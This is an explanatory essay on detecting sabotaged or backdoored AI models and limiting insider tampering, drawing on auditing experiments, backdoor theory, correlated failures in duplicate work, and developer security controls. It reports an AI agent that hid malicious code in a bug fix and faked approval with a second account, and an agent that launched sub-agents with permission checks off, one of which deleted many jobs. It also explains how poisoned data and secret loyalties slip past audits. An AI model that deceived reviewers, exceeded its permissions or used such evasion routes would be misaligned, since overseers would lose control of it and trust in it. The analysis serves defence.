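Auditors did much better when models made no effort to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless. A researcher working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised some 2,100 of them.

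All of these faults are artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that develop on their own. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected responses, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour changed. They then asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation, although each of the three tools had helped in earlier games with planted faults. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The researchers point out that most of these behaviours were simpler than the ones that matter in a real audit,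 and that the tools may do better on complicated ones, though nobody has shown this yet.

Kane and colleagues test for a suspected behaviour without needing its trigger or reading the model's activations. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and trains two copies of the model on them, one with only a small fraction of the adjustable numbers free to change and one with all of them free. The auditor then divides the first copy's behaviour score by the second's. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it, so a higher ratio suggests that the behaviour was already present. For Qwen3.6, with 5% of the numbers free, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims of running code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending drugs. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on.

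This could be very useful, because someone who plants a hidden behaviour can choose an unguessable trigger more easily than an unguessable purpose. But the auditor still has to suspect the right behaviour, or one close to it. The behaviour also already showed fairly clearly in the seven models, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### What theory rules out

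Better tools may not be enough against a determined maker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a model a backdoor that black-box testing cannot feasibly detect, and that for certain learning methods even full access to the weights and training data doesn't help. Because the full-access result is limited to those methods, it doesn't establish that every backdoor in a large language model can escape inspection. Still, a clean inspection can't serve as a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

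In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that a defender with full access to the model and enough labelled examples can reconstruct a backdoor if the attacker influenced the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. The defender can run the same procedure on as many labelled examples and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In experiments on four language models, no set-up gave the attacker a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

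This mainly helps someone who has already found the backdoor. The defender needs representative examples of the trigger at work, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from discovering that one exists. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the weights directly, as some insiders can.

### Inspection or provenance?

One could still argue that inspection will one day be enough. Whatever a model does, it does through its weights and the software that runs them, so a perfect reading of both would reveal any fault, whoever caused it, including faults that no record of the training could reveal. Anthropic notes that the data behind a bad motive may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible. An auditor with a flawless record of such a training run would find nothing incriminating in it. Anthropic doesn't claim that its tools are sufficient, and it calls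 the auditing game a toy model, but the rise from under 3% to 12–15% without any training data is progress.

The opposing view is that a model is only as trustworthy as everything that went into it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* reports work by Cambridge security researchers showing that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a machine-learning model. It concludes that trust requires assured provenance for the model, the compiling tools, the training data and even the order in which the data arrives, "in short, everything". On this view, Thompson's problem now applies to models, because a buyer who examines only the weights has not checked the tools that turn them into a running program.

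In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits rarely exposed a planted loyalty to a politician, even when the auditors already knew whom the model served. Screening the training data worked better, but it became less precise as the poisoned share shrank, and the smallest share they tried was about 3%. The 250 poisoned documents that sufficed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues were a far smaller share.

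In the hidden-objective experiment, three of four teams found a motive that the model's makers had trained it to conceal, so inspection is not hopeless. But the auditors could start from dozens of strange habits in the model's behavior, and a backdoor with a rare trigger provides no such clues. The experiment also did not include benign models made to look suspicious, which later caused a lot of trouble for Taylor and colleagues' auditors.

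This evidence also gives only partial support for provenance. A complete record of the training set would have listed the harmful documents without distinguishing them from the harmless ones. The data was useful to auditors in the repeated games because they could also inspect the model. They needed the odd behaviour and the interpretability tools to know what to search for.

For now, inspection works well for finding frequent or clumsy faults but can't reliably certify that a model has no hidden ones. It works best when the auditor also has the training data, which normally means trusting the developer that the data is genuine and complete.

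## How much protection does independent duplicate work give?

Training data helps an auditor only if the people who gathered and labelled it did their work properly. One way to check is to have someone else repeat the work. A second annotator can label the same examples, a second engineer can read the training code, or a second team can rerun the tests. Suppose each worker misses 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that two workers both miss a given fault is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With a third worker, it falls to one in a million. By this calculation, a few mediocre workers together miss fewer faults than one excellent worker, and they may cost less.

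The best evidence on how well independent duplicate work protects against error comes from software, because a computer can run a program on a million cases and count every failure. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Some advocates expected a great deal from this method. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a suggestion that developers could buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists, because voting would make up for their poor quality. These expectations depend on the versions failing independently of one another.

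### Why separate workers fail together

Having two people work separately does not make their failures independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why, with a short argument about programmers that applies equally well to annotators or reviewers.

Take everyone who might have done the job, and let θ be the share of them who would fail on one particular case. Pick two of these people at random and keep them apart. On that case both fail with probability θ × θ, since nothing connects them. Now average over all the cases that come up in use. The chance that one worker fails is the average of θ, which we can call p. The chance that both fail is the average of θ². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

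P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the variance in difficulty across cases. Unless every case is equally hard, that variance is positive, and two workers from the same population will fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts. This can be true even when the failure rate is low, because work that is nearly always easy can still include a few very hard cases.

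Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins and two equally likely conditions. Both coins land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%.

The gap is small here because the two conditions are so similar, but in real work they can differ far more. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of aircraft control software, for which landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than level flight in calm air. If one program fails, the conditions were probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail too.

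Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and each worker fails on 40% of the hard cases and 0.2% of the easy ones. Each worker then fails on 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 of all cases, or about 1.0%. Both fail on 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002², or about 0.32%, which is about 32 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all cases.

| Outcome | If failures were independent | With 2% hard cases |
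|---|---|---|
| One worker fails | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Two workers both fail | 0.01% | 0.32% |
| Three workers all fail | 0.0001% | 0.13% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.03% | 0.71% |

The second worker is still worth having, since they catch about two-thirds of the first worker's failures, but they would catch 99% if the two workers' failures were independent. Further workers add less than one might hope, because each of them also fails on 40% of the hard cases.

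If the majority wins and nobody looks into disagreements, the last row applies, and three-way voting removes less than a third of the failures. Voting makes the result worse on any case that more than half of all workers would get wrong. For example, when θ is 60%, a panel of three gives the wrong answer 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases were perhaps highly unlikely in software, but they showed that where such cases exist, adding voters can first lower the overall failure rate and then raise it.

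They had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable to them, in which the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. Under that assumption, voting among five programs cut failures about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicted a cut of more than 100,000-fold. To get below one failure in a billion, a developer would need 17 programs instead of the five predicted by the formula.

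Testing usually can't show how far a particular pair of programs falls short of independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable software. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion cases. A tester would need tens of billions of cases to check that.

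### Using different methods

The prospects improve if the two workers go about the job differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that must use different methods, so that a case may be hard for one team and easy for the other. With methods A and B, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when A's hard cases tend to be easy for B. Two methods can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

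If the second of the two workers in the previous example instead uses a method that struggles with a different 2% of cases, and nothing else changes, both workers fail on only 0.0036% of cases. That is almost 90 times lower than the 0.32% for two workers using the same method, and lower even than the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, which is closer to an auditor's job. Here θ is the chance that a method misses a particular fault. Unless every fault is equally hard to find, running the same method twice always gives less protection than independence would suggest, because the faults left after the first run are mostly ones the method is bad at finding. Switching to a different method may give more protection than independence would suggest, if the covariance between the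 two methods' θs is negative. They concede that negative covariance may be unlikely in practice between separately written programs, but they think it more plausible for fault-finding, where testers already mix methods so that one might catch what another misses. Reading the training data and examining a model's activations might complement each other in this way, though nobody knows the covariance for audits of language models.

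### The launch interceptor, in 1986 and 2026

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to take up to 100 radar echoes and a set of parameters, check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared every output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

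Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when we would expect about 126 if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on every one of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, their failure rates imply that they would have failed together less than once in a million tests. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same test as any Virginia program. A developer who picked two versions blindly might therefore have got excellent protection or almost none.

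About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one such fault, programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed this to the programmers' weak knowledge of geometry rather than to the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

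Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did. They had tested one small program, written by students, and concluded only that the method might still work but would be less reliable than the independence formula predicts.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 language models with five *harnesses* (the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions) and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. They then ran each of those 48 programs on a million random tests.

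| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115.36 |

(Ron and colleagues describe the original experiment as having 24 programs with failures, but its own table shows 21.)

The agents' failures were even more alike than one would expect from the figure of 429. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, there are 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of these 121 pairs, the two programs came from different harnesses or were written in different languages.

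Most of the trouble came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, which is only as wide as the triangle's longest side. The programs therefore reported that some sets of points did not fit when they did.

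Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is generous for the circle mistake, since the condition is clear. It fits another fault better, because the specification leaves open whether to measure an angle directly or from the other side. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not under the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires. Some students in 1986 made a similar assumption about comparing angles, which Knight and Leveson blamed on the students' poor grasp of numerical analysis.

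Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs (17,296 groups) and counted a group as failing a test if at least two members failed it. Single programs averaged 387.44 failures per million tests, and groups of three averaged 130.99.

The groups of three would have been far more reliable if their programs had failed independently. If each program fails with probability 0.000387, independent failures would make at least two fail on the same test with probability of about 3 × 0.000387², or 0.45 times in a million tests. The groups actually failed about 290 times as often.

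The averages also don't show how the improvement came about. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 had no failures, and the rest averaged about 416 each, with a maximum of 419. Voting removed all the failures unless two members of the group shared a mistake, in which case it removed very few. One program had 10,469 failures, 56% of the single-program total, while the other 47 averaged only about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program. That helps someone who can't tell in advance which program is bad, but the benefit is much smaller than the drop from 387 to 131 suggests.

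### What voting gains with language models

A single specification with one notorious trap might not be typical. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages under three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then took groups of three or five from the rest and had each group vote on the remaining tests.

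They measured reliability as the share of problems on which a program, or a voting group, passed every test. It averaged 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. They also calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if the failures had been independent. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of that gain and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs in a group came from one model, these fractions fell to 0.27 and 0.24.

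Changing the model made the most difference. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all, even though one version asked for unconventional solutions. A developer who rewords a request and asks the same model to check its work again should therefore expect little protection.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw: they used totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests may therefore reflect the same misunderstanding, which a new set of tests would expose in all of them.

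The study's estimate of what independence would give assumes that all tests within a category are equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, some of the measured correlation must therefore come from differences in difficulty between the tests, and would appear even between programmers with nothing in common. This doesn't matter for judging how much voting helps, but it means readers can't tell from the figures how far language models share bad habits, as opposed to finding the same things difficult.

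It isn't clear whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided the simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported the opposite in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Both findings may be right, because Nogueira and colleagues tested models on writing programs rather than answering set questions, and did not test the largest models.

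The two 2026 experiments on code produced compatible measurements, although Ron and colleagues call duplication useful and Nogueira and colleagues stress how little it achieves. Both found far more joint failures than independence would predict, and both found that voting beat the average single program. The main difference is that Nogueira and colleagues also compared voting with the best single program and found no gain. The strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while the better of the two reached 0.98 alone. Similarly, no group in the launch-interceptor experiment could have improved on the 27 programs that never failed.

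A developer who knows which worker is best should probably just use that worker. Duplication is most useful when the developer doesn't know, because it insures against a bad choice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reached a similar view of the earlier research in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They found clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much, and the gain was very hard to measure for any particular system.

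### Annotators who agree

People who label training data usually have no reference program to compare their answers with. If two annotators give an example the same label, the developer tends to take the label as correct.

The standard statistical treatment is Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together. The method starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority's choice, and uses it to estimate how often each annotator mistakes one category for another. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate, so one careful annotator can outweigh two careless ones. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

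The basic model assumes that annotators err independently once the correct label is fixed. Suppose three annotators each get a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so a unanimous label is wrong only about once in 730. Now suppose that the written instructions give the wrong answer for 5% of the examples, and that everyone follows them. About 7% of the unanimous labels are then wrong. The developer can't detect this from the labels alone, because annotators who follow the same bad instruction agree just as they would if they were right. The developer would have to check some labels against an outside source, or ask someone who hasn't read the instructions.

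### Faults planted in what both workers share

An attacker can exploit this weakness by rewriting the labelling instructions or poisoning a dataset that two teams both use, and needs to tamper only once to corrupt both sets of results. In the Eckhardt-Lee formula, the attacker pushes θ close to 100% on the cases that contain a chosen trigger. If these make up one case in a million, each model fails on about one case in a million. If the failures were independent, both models would fail together about once in a million million cases, but here they fail together about once in a million. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues could have poisoned two models as well as one if both had trained on the same text.

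Separate data would help, but it is harder to arrange than separate staff, because two teams that collect their own text still take much of it from the same public web. Ron and colleagues note that the language models in their experiment may have shared training text, even though rival companies built them.

Even if the attacker reaches only one of the two models, comparing them will reveal the backdoor only if someone happens to use an input that contains the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the models will agree or differ only as any two models do. Duplicate work is therefore much better at finding honest errors than tampering, because honest errors can appear without a trigger and two people will at least sometimes make different ones.

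### When the second check changes the first

The calculations so far assume that each worker is as careful as they would be alone. Hospitals offer a test of this assumption, because many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 of those (1%) were checked independently. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose before the colleague had worked it out. Where the rules required a double check, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check,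 but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

This is poor evidence against independent checking, since the nurses hardly ever did it. It is better evidence that requiring two people doesn't by itself produce two independent judgements. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check without being required to. The checks may have worked better because the nurses were paying attention, or more careful nurses may have been more likely to check. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

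The prospect of a second check may also make the first worker less careful, and the second may relax because a competent colleague has already looked. In the worked example, both workers failed on 0.32% of cases, compared with 1.0% for one worker alone. If carelessness raises each worker's failure rate on hard cases from 40% to 70%, both fail on 0.98% of cases, and the pair gives almost no more protection than one careful worker. The advocates who thought each version of a program could be less reliable because voting would make up the difference were deliberately recommending a mild form of this relaxation.

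A developer can reduce the problem by hiding the first worker's answer until the second has recorded one, and by including some cases whose answers are already known. Neither measure stops the same cases from being hard for both workers, but the developer can use the known answers to estimate how often both are wrong, which agreement rates alone don't measure.

### When the workers disagree

When two workers give different answers, this shows that at least one has made a mistake only if the question has a single right answer. Often it doesn't, or nobody can establish what it is. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did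 not. Estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from slightly lower than lighter-skinned players' odds to almost three times as high.

The teams had made different but defensible choices, for instance about which other features of the players and matches to take into account. Readers of a single team's analysis would have seen one answer, without knowing how much it depended on those choices. Duplicating the work revealed that dependence, although it didn't show which team was right. The majority view wouldn't have settled that either, since most of the teams might have shared a mistaken assumption, and all of them used the same records.

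When two programs disagree, some safety systems don't need to determine which one is right, because they can fall back on a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself after a short delay, and the aircraft could fly and land safely using backup procedures. On part of the Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

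Treating disagreement as an alarm also lets through fewer errors than voting, and it needs fewer workers. In the worked example, a majority of three is wrong on 0.71% of cases, while two workers who stop whenever they differ let through at most the 0.32% on which both fail. However, every false alarm causes a delay. A company preparing to release a model has a similar safe state, since it can postpone the release until someone explains why two evaluations differ. It may be reluctant to do so when a competitor is about to launch, or when honest evaluations differ so often that staff stop taking the alarm seriously.

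### Comparing compilers bit for bit

Duplicate work gives strong protection in Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, the remedy for Thompson's corrupt compiler, because the result is either a match or a mismatch.

The checker compiles the source code of the suspect compiler, A, with an unrelated compiler, B, and then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. The first output will not match A, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But if B works correctly, the first output should behave as A's source specifies, and so should an untampered copy of A. When each compiles A's source, they should therefore produce identical files. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had published years earlier, and the comparison detected the corruption.

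Most of the difficulties with duplicate work don't arise here. The checker doesn't need to guess what triggers Thompson's code, because the code acts when the compiler is compiled, and the check does exactly that. A mismatch doesn't have to be settled by a vote, because an engineer can find the differing bits and trace their cause, which may be innocent, such as a date that the compiler writes into the file. Compiler B can be slow, old and full of faults, as long as it translates this one source correctly.

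Common-mode failure is still possible. If A and B share an ancestor that carried the hidden code, both may reproduce it, and the files will match. But the checker can repeat the test with several compilers, including some written before A existed, and an attacker would have had to corrupt them all to go undetected. This protects much better than relying on two programmers with similar training to make different mistakes.

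Ordinary training does not produce exactly the same result every time, so a mismatch between two runs is not evidence of tampering unless the checker knows how much honest runs can differ.

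## How can a developer limit what one insider can do?

A developer that can't prove a finished model is clean can still make it hard for any one person to corrupt it. Most of the controls come from ordinary computer security and accounting, and each stops only some of the things an insider could do.

### Six controls

*Least access* means giving people only the permissions their job requires. The Beijing engineer who erased 89 terabytes of another department's work could do so because he had full administrator rights. Under least access his command would have failed. But the people who maintain a dataset must be able to change it, so this control can't stop them from corrupting it.

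*Separation of duties* splits a job so that nobody can finish it alone. For example, the engineer who writes a data filter doesn't also choose its tests or deploy it, so an engineer who weakens the filter has to get it past a tester. Two people who conspire can still deploy a weakened filter, as can one person who deceives the other.

*Two-person approval* applies the same idea to a single act, such as merging code or copying weights. It stops a lone insider from making a change that a colleague would immediately object to, as long as the software enforces the rule. At xAI, whoever changed Grok's instructions got around the review. Software can only check that two accounts were involved, though, and one person may control both. A security blogger's summary of an Anthropic document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how an AI agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July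 tests hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make the change look approved.

*Tamper-evident logs* stop insiders from hiding what they did. Each entry contains a digest of the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry must also recompute all the later ones. An insider who controls the whole log can do this, so someone other than the insider has to keep the log, or at least a copy of the latest digest. A public transparency log also lets outsiders check for changes. These logs don't prevent the insider from acting, and they don't reveal actions they didn't record.

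Anthropic ran into that last problem, according to the same blog post. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this.

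*Vetting* can keep out applicants with a known history of fraud or theft, but not a spy with a clean record or an employee who becomes resentful later. It also has to cover everyone with access. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people whom only Anthropic's data vendors had vetted, and who worked for those vendors, used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

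*Protected reporting channels* let people raise a concern with someone other than their manager without risking their jobs. They matter most when the suspect is an executive who can override the other controls. Tips can also reveal what monitoring misses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. That route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. A channel is useless if nobody notices anything or if staff don't trust the person who receives the reports.

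### One change to the training data

Suppose an engineer wants to plant a backdoor by adding 250 poisoned examples to a fine-tuning dataset. The engineer puts them in an update that also reformats 39,750 harmless examples, and describes the whole update as a formatting fix.

| Step | Weak rules | Strong rules |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone on the team can edit the dataset | The engineer can only propose an update, and a separate service writes it |
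| Choice of reviewer | The engineer asks a friend | The system picks someone who knows the dataset |
| What the reviewer reads | The engineer's description and 20 examples | A full comparison of the old and new files |
| After approval | The engineer can still edit the file | The approval covers one digest, and the training job rejects any other file |
| Record | A log on a server that the engineer runs | A log that the security team keeps |

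Under the weak rules, the engineer could add the poisoned examples after the friend approves the update, then delete the log entry. Even if the examples were there during the review, the friend would probably miss them. If the friend picks 20 of the 40,000 examples at random and would recognise any poisoned one, the chance of seeing none is 0.99375^20, or about 88%.

Under the strong rules, the comparison separates the 250 new examples from those with only formatting changes, so the reviewer can read all 250. The engineer has to write poison that looks harmless even to a close reader, which is harder but not impossible. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data. If the backdoor is discovered later, the log will at least link the engineer to the exact file.

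### When two approvals are worth less than one

Many companies let authors choose their own reviewers. Suppose ten people may review a change. Eight are careful and miss a well-hidden fault 10% of the time, while the other two are overworked and miss it 60% of the time. One reviewer picked at random will miss the fault 20% of the time. Two picked at random will both miss it about 3.6% of the time, if they err independently.

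An author who wants the fault to get through will pick the two overworked colleagues, who will both miss it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Two approvals from reviewers the author chose are therefore weaker than one from a reviewer chosen at random. Honest authors may cause the same problem by asking whoever usually approves fastest.

Random assignment doesn't help if both reviewers rely on the same summary. Say that each reviewer misses the fault 20% of the time when reading the change itself, so that two independent reviewers both miss it 4% of the time. On busy days, which make up 30% of the total, both read only the author's summary, which leaves out the harmful part. The chance that both miss it is then:

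0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.328

One reviewer with the same habits would miss a harmful change 44% of the time, so the second approval lowers the risk only to about 33%. More reviewers could never bring it below 30%, because on busy days they would all read the same summary. An AI-written summary has the same weakness, especially if the same model wrote the change.

### Whether reviewers keep up

Reviewers have more to read now that AI writes so much code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged code changes per engineer within a year. The company provided records of 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

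To estimate the effect of AI tools on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly code changes before and after the developer started using the tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Code changes per active developer roughly doubled by April 2026, and the researchers' main estimate links AI use to a 1.46-fold increase. They had no comparison group for code review, so they reported only the trends.

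| Share of proposed changes | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If the percentages and the totals start from the same period, reviewers did more work, covering more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

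Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures may exaggerate the decline. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Part of the shift was deliberate, since the company had begun to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The figures also come from a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools, set no limit on its spending on them, and sells customer-support software rather than training leading models.

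The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that the measure misses many defects. It provides no evidence about tampering, since engineers wouldn't notice a well-made backdoor and so wouldn't reverse it.

A developer can save reviewers' time by listing in advance the kinds of changes that may skip human review, but a malicious insider who knows the list will try to make a harmful change look exempt. Developers should therefore keep changes to training data, data filters and test code off the list, however routine they look.

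### Defence in layers

Because every control has gaps, Banerjee and Aarne recommend *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection, so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. Their first layer, infrastructure security, applies access controls, approvals and logs to the data, the filters and the weights.

For data, they propose storage that nobody can overwrite, copies in separate places, regular digest checks, and a record of every filter or transformation. The record should also include which model wrote each synthetic example. They would keep the filters' design secret and divide it among teams, so that no insider knows how to write poisoned data that passes every filter. To check that nobody has weakened a filter, staff would plant examples that it should catch, known as *canaries*. An insider who can recognise the canaries could weaken the filter so that it still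 catches them but little else.

Several people would have to authorise a model before it goes into service, and someone independent would check that it matches the approved checkpoint. Nobody can do the same check during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed digest to compare them with. Saving a full record of each step would help, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to need too much storage.

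The second and third layers are audits of the training data and of the finished model. The fourth is *AI control*, in which operators assume that the deployed model may be compromised, so they monitor what it does, limit it to narrow tasks and run it in isolated environments.

Several layers of defense may fail together against an insider, because one person may know how they work or have the authority to switch them off. How much a data filter helps, for example, depends on where the attacker can add documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, would still be enough to plant a backdoor. Nobody has tested this on a model that large. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an outsider would have to supply a thousand times as much. That is a serious obstacle, even though it would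 make up only 0.00029% of the text. An insider who can add documents after the filter has run would still need only 250.

Banerjee and Aarne describe all four layers as significantly underdeveloped. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence-agency teams try to break into developers' systems and security firms, starting with various levels of access, try to corrupt models on test equipment. These exercises would provide better evidence than a written list of controls because the testers would look for gaps between the controls.

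### What developers claim, and what regulators could ask

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which Delaney and colleagues quote, requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it, but does not claim that they already do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 puts sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the company's current protections, because stopping them would need "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

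According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies from stealing its model weights. The protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop them. The report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of permitted programs, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. In the published version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the controls without showing which six.

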